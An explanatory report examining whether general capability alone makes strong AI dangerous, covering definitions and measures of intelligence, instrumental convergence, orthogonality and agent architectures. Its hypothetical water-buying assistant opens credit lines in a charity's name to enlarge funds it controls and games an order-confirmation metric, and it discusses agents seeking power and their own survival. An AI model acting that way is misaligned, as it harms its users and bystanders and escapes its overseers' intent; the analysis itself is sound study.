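# Whether general capability alone makes a strong AI dangerous

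## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Much research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns strong AI, meaning systems that match or outperform skilled people at most intellectual work. The usual argument that such a system would be dangerous starts from its goals. Developers train the system, it ends up pursuing something they did not intend, and it is good enough at the pursuit to do great damage. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out roughly this argument before examining its gaps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future).

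Some writers argue that general capability is itself dangerous. Their claim has two parts. The first is that general capability is just the ability to work out effective behaviour in situations nobody prepared the system for. The second is that this ability makes a strong AI dangerous whatever its goals are, even if none of them are misaligned.

In this report, an objective is the result a system works towards in a given task, whoever supplied it. Capability is how well the system achieves its objective, whether that objective is good or bad. Generality is how wide a range of tasks the system does well. A chess program is highly capable but has almost no generality. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over time to pursue an objective, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to bring about a particular result. A standing goal is a result that a system pursues across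 tasks without anyone asking for it. A standing goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what the developers or users intend.

The claim's description of general capability is close to a definition, and several writers use similar ones. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) take general intelligence to be the ability to solve arbitrary solvable problems. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Bensinger (2023) uses the term for whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves open how many fields the skill covers.

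These are not interchangeable, and an argument can go wrong by switching between them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recounts Müller and Cannon's objection that the standard argument for existential risk does this. They object that one premise is about general intelligence and the other only about instrumental intelligence, while the conclusion needs both to be about the same thing. An argument about general capability could make the same mistake. If it defines general capability as finding what works, it cannot later include ambition or wisdom in that definition to show that general capability is dangerous.

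### Sufficient, necessary or multiplying

The part about risk has at least three readings, and they need different evidence.

The boldest version of the claim is that any system with enough general capability poses a serious risk of harm, whatever the system is for. Taken literally, this is a universal claim, so a single kind of safe and highly capable system would refute it. Cohen and his co-authors offer a candidate, an algorithm for AGI that they argue would not seek arbitrary power in the long run. Even if they are right, it would only be a partial counterexample, because a system that doesn't seek power can still serve a malicious user. Defenders mostly make a weaker claim. Bensinger, for instance, grants that some plans for very hard tasks are harmless but holds that the vast majority are not.

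On another reading, the claim is that an AI cannot be dangerous without general capability. This is false for ordinary harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The paper's examples of such local harms include car crashes and biased hiring tools, which require very little generality. The reading is more plausible for severe harm, and developers partly rely on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind staff first test whether a model has the abilities a malicious user would need to cause severe harm, and add safeguards against misuse only if it does. But those tests look for particular abilities, so the practice commits the company only to the view that *some* capability is necessary, which is weaker than saying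 that generality is. Even if general capability were necessary for danger, that would not show that it is sufficient, as the original claim requires.

On the remaining reading, capability multiplies harm that comes from some other source. Grey and Segerie argue along these lines when they explain why rising capability is a concern, writing that more capable systems create risks on a larger scale. If this reading is right, a strong AI is dangerous only when there is some source of harm for its capability to multiply, and removing every such source would leave a system that is both powerful and safe.

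The multiplier and sufficiency readings differ in practice only if someone can remove every source of danger, which depends on what those sources are. If some source always remains, enough capability makes any system dangerous, and a developer has the same reasons for caution on either reading.

### Four places where harm can start

Suppose the organiser of a charity run asks an AI assistant to get 5,000 bottles of drinking water by tomorrow morning. The assistant has a payment card, email and a web browser. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how agents like this one, built on language models, work. The user states an objective in plain words, the model develops a plan, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

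Harm could start with a misaligned standing goal. Suppose training has left the assistant with a tendency to increase the funds it controls. It buys the water the organiser asked for, but it also opens credit lines with four wholesalers in the charity's name and leaves them open for later use. The trouble comes from a goal the assistant had before she made her request.

The danger could start with a misspecified objective, where the goal that is stated or rewarded differs from what the person wanted. Perhaps the developers trained the assistant to maximise the number of orders confirmed before a deadline. It then orders from a seller whose website confirms every order at once but ships three weeks later. The assistant gets a perfect score, but the runners have nothing to drink. *AI risk*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, gives a grimmer example, in which a spam filter that became intelligent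 and powerful could reduce the number of spam messages by having all spammers killed.

The assistant may also faithfully carry out a harmful objective. The customer this time is a reseller who knows that the town's mains supply will fail tomorrow and wants to empty the shops tonight and sell the bottles at ten times the price. The assistant does exactly what he tells it to. This is misuse, in which a person directs a capable system to a harmful end. Grey and Segerie note that in such cases the system may function exactly as its designers intended.

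Finally, a plan that nobody objected to can cause harm through its side effects. The organiser is honest, the objective is right, and she would have approved the plan, which is to buy water from every shop within twenty miles. The water arrives on time, but the next day, in a heatwave, two care homes find the shelves bare. This case overlaps with misspecification, since one could say her objective should have included not stripping the shops. But here the runners get the result everyone wanted, and the damage falls on people outside the task. Cohen and his co-authors have the same pattern in mind on a far larger scale when they compare a very capable and indifferent AI to humans, who threaten many species without bearing them any ill will.

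It is not obvious whether greater capability makes side effects better or worse overall. Shah and colleagues discuss a neighbouring category, mistakes, with the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns it out. They list better capability as one remedy, because a more capable agent would foresee the damage more often. But greater capability also lets a system do more, and a weak assistant could not have cleared every shop within twenty miles by morning. A system that foresees a side effect also still needs some reason to avoid it.

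### What "absent misaligned goals" leaves in

A system with no misaligned goals would lack the standing goal that kept the credit lines open, but the late delivery, the reseller and the empty shelves would all remain possible. So the claim that capability is dangerous without misaligned goals is less paradoxical than it sounds, and some of the disagreement is about wording.

The definition of misalignment matters most when an objective is misspecified. Grey and Segerie count specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective against the intention behind it, as a form of misalignment. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as a case where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they acknowledge that this covers only part of what other researchers mean by the word. On their definition, the late delivery looks like misalignment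 if the assistant had the shipping date and ordered regardless, but it was a mistake if the assistant had no idea. (They also use "knowing" very broadly, to include biases a model has picked up in training.) Showing that capable systems game their objectives therefore shows danger without misaligned *standing goals*, but whether it shows danger without misalignment depends on which definition is used.

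Broader surveys have the same difficulty. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them partly by whether a human or an AI caused the harm and whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Slattery and colleagues could not attribute 21% of the risks they coded to either humans or AI alone, because the source was ambiguous or described an interaction between the two. Their classification also has no separate category for misspecification. For the charity organiser, the late delivery and the empty shelves are both unexpected outcomes of pursuing a goal.

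### Two theses about goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few means, such as resources and survival, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom's list also includes better cognition, better technology and keeping one's final goals (those pursued for their own sake) unchanged. Tarsney groups most of these together as power. Survival is on the list because an agent that no longer exists cannot achieve even a simple goal, such as fetching coffee. Giving an agent a modest goal may not prevent it from pursuing these means. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips and, having made them, goes on using resources to check the count, since each check makes success slightly more certain. He adds that this requires that checking not take away anything else the agent cares about, which is a demanding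 condition for any system with a budget and a deadline.

The thesis bears on the claim because an AI can pursue these means without having a misaligned standing goal. An assistant that opens a spare supplier account in case a lorry breaks down is serving the organiser's own objective. Tarsney names two further premises needed to get from the usefulness of these means to catastrophe. The first is that developers could not be very confident, before deployment, that they had trained such tendencies out. The second is that a superhuman agent that valued power as a means would put humanity at risk. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Other philosophers doubt that anyone has shown power to be a convergent means at all, and the existing theorems about it rest on fairly specific assumptions. Tarsney also leaves open whether a very capable system has to be an agent, though he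 expects people to build agents anyway because they are useful.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment.

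The orthogonality thesis does not imply anything about how likely bad goals are, just as a paint shop's ability to paint any car pink does not show how many pink cars are on the road. To estimate that likelihood, one would have to know how developers make their systems, including what data they use, what behaviour they reward and which models they discard. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, not practical ease, and *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) warns that being able to build something is no reason to expect that anyone will. Bostrom separately conjectured in 2012 that an AI which only calculates digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with humanlike values. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether that conjecture fits systems that learn from enormous amounts of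 human writing.

Objections to the thesis are often also about likelihood. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the scenario of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence has built-in values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may well be true of organisms, and it could be a reason to expect some kinds of mind more than others, but it does not make the other kinds impossible. The thesis removes the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system would be benevolent because it was intelligent. A defender of the sufficiency reading has to show that danger follows from nearly all the goals an AI might have, including those that look harmless, but she does not have to predict which ones it will have.

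### The main positions

*AI risk* claims that extreme intelligence would give an AI power, and that most goals become dangerous once the AI is powerful. Bensinger thinks the danger lies in the plans that succeed at very hard tasks, whoever or whatever produces them. Richard Ngo, replying to an earlier version of that argument, says his core worry is agents that try to achieve goals (the exchange is copied beneath *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*). *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) says the true risk is that people specify a capable agent's goals wrongly or incompletely. Grey and Segerie treat misuse, misalignment and effects on whole social systems as distinct causes of harm that all grow with capability. Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment, and think honest AI mistakes are much less likely than either to cause severe harm.

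## How general capability is defined and measured

The first part of the claim equates general capability with the ability to work out how to act effectively in situations nobody prepared the system for. Several researchers have tried to make ideas like this measurable, but they disagree about whether to measure what a system can already do or how readily it learns to do more. Some philosophers doubt that there is a single ability to measure.

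### Scoring an agent across all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condense well-known informal definitions of intelligence into the single statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn that statement into a formula.

"Universal Intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it isn't told how. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may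 be better, and a player who keeps a tally will notice and switch, which shows a very small amount of general capability.

The formula adds up an agent's success over every environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
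- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
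- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the final score, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simple ones more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Under these weights, an agent that favors simple explanations will do better on average than one that doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and success in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

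The choice of weights strongly affects the score. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another counts about a billionth as much. A realistic model of a hospital or a stock exchange would presumably take far more bits than a coin game, so an AI's ability to do anything there, good or bad, would barely affect its score.

Adding up the weighted rewards also hides how an agent's success is distributed. Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.5 in all three gets the same score, since (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.5) = 0.5. If the generalist earned only 0.4 in each environment, it would rank below the specialist.

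Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. It gets a very low score, partly because chess is a complicated environment with a small weight. A specialist in a simple environment would score higher. Very high scores require breadth. In the three-environment example, an agent with a score of 0.9 must earn at least 0.6 in every environment. A middling score is ambiguous, because it could come from either a specialist or a generalist.

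AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the best expected reward, gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI. Computers also can't calculate an agent's exact score, because there is no general method for calculating $K$. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

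### Separating capability from generality

One way to tell a specialist from a generalist is to plot the share of tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, in a more technical sense than usual. The agent's generality depends on how concentrated that area is among the easier tasks. A fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

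In symbols, let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Its capability $\Psi$ and the average difficulty $H$ of the tasks it solves are

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad H = \frac{1}{\Psi}\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

The successes of a fully general agent run evenly from difficulty 0 up to $\Psi$, so their average difficulty is $\Psi/2$. The spread, $S = \sqrt{\Psi(2H - \Psi)}$, measures how far an agent departs from this pattern. It is zero for a fully general agent and grows as the agent fails easy tasks and solves harder ones. Generality is $1/S$, and a rescaled version runs from −1 to 1. Here are three agents facing tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

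| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three have the same capability but are very different agents. A chess program given a wide range of tasks would look most like the bottom row, since it solves some extremely hard problems and fails at trivial ones.

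Real test results also show a difference between capability and generality. When 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters, two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series built from such steps but failed on easier series that followed other patterns. Among the people, the more capable tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36, but among 496 people solving maze puzzles there was almost no relationship (0.03). So developers who make a system more capable in this sense cannot assume that it has also become more general.

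The weak point in measuring generality is the scale of difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while clearing a table is easy for a person and hard for most machines. Choosing which task counts as easy therefore partly determines which system counts as general. The choice matters even within a narrow field. When 419 programs classified the same 150 flowers, a kind of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a quite different program, a support vector machine, was the most general under another.

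These tests also measure what a system can do when tested. A system that had practised every easy task in advance would count as fully general without ever having faced an unfamiliar one. The claim is about settings nobody prepared the system for, so it needs a measure that accounts for preparation.

### Skills held and skills gained

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that high skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in the necessary knowledge or by supplying so much training data that the system hardly meets anything new. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it needed, how wide a range of tasks it can learn, and how different those tasks are from what it has seen before.

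Suppose the charity organiser's assistant from the water-bottle example has to order from a wholesaler with an unusual website. One version of the assistant has practised on that website 10,000 times. Another has never seen it, but reads the help page, makes two mistakes and then places the order. A test that only checks whether the water arrives will score them equally. Under Chollet's definition, the second gets more credit. If the wholesaler redesigns the website, the second will probably still manage to order, while the first may not.

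Chollet has a more extreme example, a program that stores a great many situations along with a good response to each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in storage and gives the same response. With unlimited data this program could master any video game, yet its ability to generalise would stay exactly as weak as it was at the start. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were rather like this. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had 45,000 years' worth of play behind it and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, people who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. (Chollet's verdict applies to the systems of that time, and he allowed that later ones might generalise better.)

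Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of novelty. A situation may be new to the system but familiar to its developers, who could have built in a response, or it may be new to both. He calls success in the second kind "developer-aware generalisation", which is almost exactly what the claim means by handling situations nobody prepared the system for. The idea is older than his paper, which quotes a paraphrase of the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that AI meant getting machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

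Legg and Hutter take a different view of preparation. They discuss a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. They don't care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or a table. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it gets a high score. Chollet would see no generalisation in the table, because whoever filled it in had to foresee every situation.

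Legg and Hutter's measure, like Chollet's, gives some credit for learning quickly. Agents start each environment without knowing its rules, and an agent that learns them sooner will often collect more reward. Unlike Chollet's, their measure makes no deduction for knowledge that a developer built in.

Chollet's definition is closer to the claim than a count of skills would be, because it measures how well a system deals with what is new to it. But that does not make it a better measure of danger. A system that learns very efficiently but has barely started learning can do very little, good or bad. The assistant with 10,000 practice orders can strip every shop in town as thoroughly as the one that taught itself. Much the same would be true of a system that needed an enormous amount of training data to become skilled at breaking into computers. Efficient learning does make a system less predictable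 in one way. If a system's abilities come from preparation, its developers have at least some record of what they prepared it for, whereas an efficient learner can acquire abilities after they have finished testing it.

### One capacity or many

All of these measures assume that there is some general ability to measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers' disagreements about AI often stem from a disagreement over this assumption, which usually goes unnoticed. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines all have to some degree, and that science can discover how it works and rank systems by it. Pluralists think there are many separate capacities, each tied to the surroundings in which it developed, with no common scale for comparing them.

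Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in what direction they have gone. This would work very badly in a forest, where it is better to steer by landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. A realist can reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the person describing it. Observing ants seems unlikely to settle this, because almost any two tasks look alike when described abstractly enough.

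Oldenburg and her co-authors point out an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

Few people hold either view in its pure form, and Chollet combines the two. Oldenburg and colleagues use his benchmark as an example of realist thinking, because it is meant to test a general ability that different kinds of system might share. But Chollet says it makes no sense to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense. He compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the savannah and can adapt to climbing Everest or swimming the Channel, but they are useless in most of the universe. He thinks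 minds are limited in a similar way, since people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject any attempt to reduce intelligence to one number. They accept a definition very close to Legg and Hutter's informal one, that intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they argue that there are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model could give a very different answer.

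In the three-environment example, changing the weights from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would lower the specialist's score from 0.5 to 0.25 and leave the generalist's at 0.5. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. They admit that choosing a different machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents but say that nobody has found an elegant solution.

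Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman ones in others. Even within one area, it may combine brilliant work with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can make a program that usually recognises objects very well badly misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody thinks people lack general intelligence just because they fall for optical illusions. By the same reasoning, they say, a high IQ test score does not show that an AI has the wider abilities that usually go with such a score in a person.

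This is a good argument against ranking every system on one scale, but it leaves much of the claim unrefuted. If one system does at least as well as another at every task and better at some, it will never rank lower, whatever weights one picks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also don't deny that some systems succeed in a wider range of goals and environments than others. They think general intelligence is just this breadth, which one can believe in without believing that a single capacity produces it.

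Realists reply that general intelligence is needed to explain the breadth of human abilities. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI, point out that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface of the sea. Neither could survive where the other lives. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Evolution cannot have given people separate instincts for building aircraft and submarines, so a more general ability must be responsible.

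Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Chollet that one should judge generality by how much a system can learn, and they give an example of learning that transfers. Alice has just moved to a new town and memorises the route to each place she needs to go, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps apply what she has learned to planning the streets of another town.

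The example of the falcon and the whale is persuasive evidence that a mind can be far more general than the conditions that shaped it, but weaker evidence that this generality comes from a single capacity. Nobody designs a submarine alone, and the people who built the first ones relied on centuries of other people's discoveries. Language, imitation, planning and skilled hands might together explain the achievement, without any one of them being general intelligence. The first part of the claim would still hold if a handful of abilities together let a system cope with a very wide range of unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that generality comes in degrees and that there is no mature theory of how it works.

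### Where each view puts the danger

If realists are right, dangerous abilities will tend to arrive together with useful ones. An AI that is good at finding software faults to repair is already close to being able to find faults to exploit. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training would help only until it learned or worked out what was missing. But a few well-chosen tests would reveal a lot, because a system's results on some tasks would help predict its results on the rest. Oldenburg and her co-authors find that realists tend to see superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every area) as the main risk, and to want regulation based on how capable a system is, whatever its use. They also describe realists as expecting very capable systems to develop coherent goals. That is a further assumption, since a single capacity for solving problems could in principle exist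 without any standing goals, and Müller and Cannon's distinction between two senses of intelligence is a reason not to confuse the two.

Pluralists look for danger in particular systems used for particular tasks. Oldenburg and her co-authors mention biased algorithms in criminal justice, misinformation and job losses. Pluralists therefore tend to favour rules that depend on where a system is used, as the European Union's AI Act largely does. Their view is also a problem for the strongest version of the claim, that any system with *enough* general capability is dangerous, because without a common scale no fixed amount counts as enough. A defender would have to specify which abilities she means, perhaps deceiving people, acquiring money and breaking into computers. The claim would then be easier to test, but it would be about a dangerous combination of skills, which a system could lack despite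 having great general capability. Pluralism is easier to reconcile with the idea that capability multiplies harm from other sources, because each separate ability can make some kinds of harm worse.

The danger of strange intelligence is easy to overlook. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take up a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman could be caught off guard. An AI might be better than any person at persuasion while still making absurd counting mistakes, and anyone who judged it by those mistakes would underestimate it. This unevenness also makes safety testing harder. If a system's abilities do not come in familiar combinations, showing that it cannot help make a biological weapon is little evidence that it cannot take down a power grid. Testers would have to check each dangerous ability separately, including any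 they had not thought of.

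## How a system works out behaviour for a situation it has not met

Measures of generality record whether a system coped with a new situation, but not how it did so. How it did so matters here because the process has several steps, and a system can be strong at one and weak at another.

Suppose the charity organiser's assistant goes to order its 5,000 bottles and finds that the wholesaler went bankrupt overnight. Nobody prepared it for this. It could work out what to do in six steps:

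1. It takes in the situation and the objective. The wholesaler's website shows a notice from the liquidators, and the organiser still needs the water by morning.
2. It models the situation, which means working out what is going on and what would follow from different actions. No order placed here will ship, and the supermarkets close at ten.
3. It generates candidate actions, such as ringing another wholesaler, buying from supermarkets or hiring a water tanker.
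4. It scores each candidate by how likely it is to get the water there in time.
5. It acts on the best one and rings a second wholesaler, who has only 3,000 bottles.
6. It revises its model and its plan, orders the 3,000 and looks for the other 2,000 in the shops.

The third and fourth steps together are optimisation, which means choosing among possible actions by how well they are likely to do on an objective. Harm counts against an action only if it lowers the action's score. If the assistant scores its options only by whether the water will arrive, its choice will be the same even if the care homes find bare shelves the next day.

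### Three ways of building the process

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards, and the model adapts only to its prompt, the text it receives. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, gives a small example. A model that is told "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2, although it has almost certainly never encountered that string as a variable. If the model goes through anything like the six steps, it does so inside the network, where people cannot easily follow them.

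A model that has to answer straight away has little chance to revise. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that models answering this way still did badly in March 2026 on its 2019 puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. (Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, co-founded the organisation.) Models improved when developers got them to reason at length before answering, so that they could try out an idea and drop it if it didn't work.

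AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, carried out the steps explicitly. One network suggested promising moves, another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and a search procedure followed the best lines many moves ahead. It could find good moves in positions that had never come up in an earlier game. But its model of the world was the rules of Go, which its programmers had written in. It could consider only board positions, so it could not represent or plan for other events, such as a power cut in the playing hall.

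If nobody supplies the rules, a search program can build its own model by trial and error. It records each state it reaches and the action that led there, then searches this map for a route to a win. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) applies this to an early set of the foundation's newer puzzles, which are small computer games without instructions. The organisers allowed a program up to 96,000 moves in a single game. A person can finish most of the current games in a few minutes. Exploring this way works in a game that a program can play very fast, but an assistant with one night to find water by phone doesn't have time for that many attempts.

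The most flexible arrangement is a language model in a loop, like the charity organiser's assistant. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, carries out each action the model picks and reports the result back to it. The harness may also give the model a memory and tools, such as a place to run code, which let it build its own explicit search. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that works out how an unknown environment behaves by writing a program that models it.

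GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did something similar in a maze game with guards. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it started with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added the rules of combat and the movements of the patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra wrote its own version of the rules from what it saw, whereas AlphaGo's programmers had to supply the rules of Go.

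### What "optimising its own behaviour" can mean

Warnings about strong AI often mention that it could optimise its own behaviour. This might mean revising its plan during a task, carrying lessons from one task to the next, or changing its own code or training. Current systems are better at some of these than others.

Agents routinely revise their plans within a task. An agent does this when it gets an error message from a website and tries another way, and Astra did it when it added the patrols to its maze program.

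Systems are much worse at carrying lessons between tasks. The weights normally stay fixed, so a lesson survives only if the software saves it, usually as text, and shows it to the model next time. The model must also have written down something useful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers at the institute Epoch gave leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a scratchpad for lessons from a complex board game. The models played no better after 30 trials.

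Some systems change their own code, but within limits that people set. Kirgis and colleagues list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code and stay in the pool if they score well on two programming tests, while parts of the search process never change. They also mention OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. But when they asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to improve the harness for their own experiments, it made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to address the main problems.

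*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This suggests that this third kind of self-optimisation is becoming less hypothetical, although the rating is OpenAI's own assessment of a capability, and a model does not change itself by helping researchers build its successor.

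### Whether generality is all or nothing

Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and an animal's instincts amount to a stock of them. The generator produces new ones. Faced with an unfamiliar environment, it quickly arrives at guidelines for doing well there, without much trial and error. (He also thinks it always works towards some goal, which is a separate claim.)

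Ruthenis argues that a system either has this ability or lacks it. One of his analogies is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A Turing-complete computer can simulate any other computer, but one that falls just short cannot. He thinks people can likewise model any system, at least with pen and paper, and that anything acting in a world too large to fit in its mind needs the same ability.

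He allows that the ability could start out weak. The general part of a system might get little computing power, or old heuristics might usually override it, so the visible leap could come some time after the internal one. Humans, for example, remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size.

If he is right, there is a natural threshold at which a system has "enough" general capability, which the strongest version of the claim had lacked. Developers would also have to worry that safety methods they had tested on systems below the threshold would fail above it.

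In 2023 Ruthenis believed that language models fell short of general intelligence. In his view, training gives a model a vast tree of stored methods, from "learn the name of a variable" at the bottom, through "solve an equation", up to "do mathematical reasoning". Given a prompt, the model selects some of these methods and fills in the blanks, but only further training can add a new method. He concedes that a large enough stock of methods might eventually amount to full general intelligence, but suspects that this is a hugely inefficient way to achieve it.

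Critics reply that the underlying abilities grow continuously. Being able to read a newspaper unaided might be a yes-or-no matter, but the reader's vocabulary grew a few words at a time. An AI's methods could broaden just as gradually until they cover any situation, with no sudden leap at that point. A commenter beneath Ruthenis's essay uses his analogy with Turing-completeness to argue against him. Some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, so if thinking is similar, AI may have crossed the threshold with the neural networks of 1995, and developers would have been studying systems above it ever since. The commenter adds that people once thought logic, strategy games, language and art all required some core of generality, but engineers proved able to build each one piece by piece.

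Ruthenis admits his view is hard to test. A model that plays a new game well may just be blending its methods for two similar games. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing, but he thinks only a strongly superhuman system could do that. A less demanding test would be to remove all trace of an existing field from the training data, give the model the problems that led people to invent the field, and see how far it gets.

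### Unfamiliar games

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a more practical test of much the same thing. It consists of turn-based games that the player has not seen before, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The prompt gives an AI model the goal of winning, but the model has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

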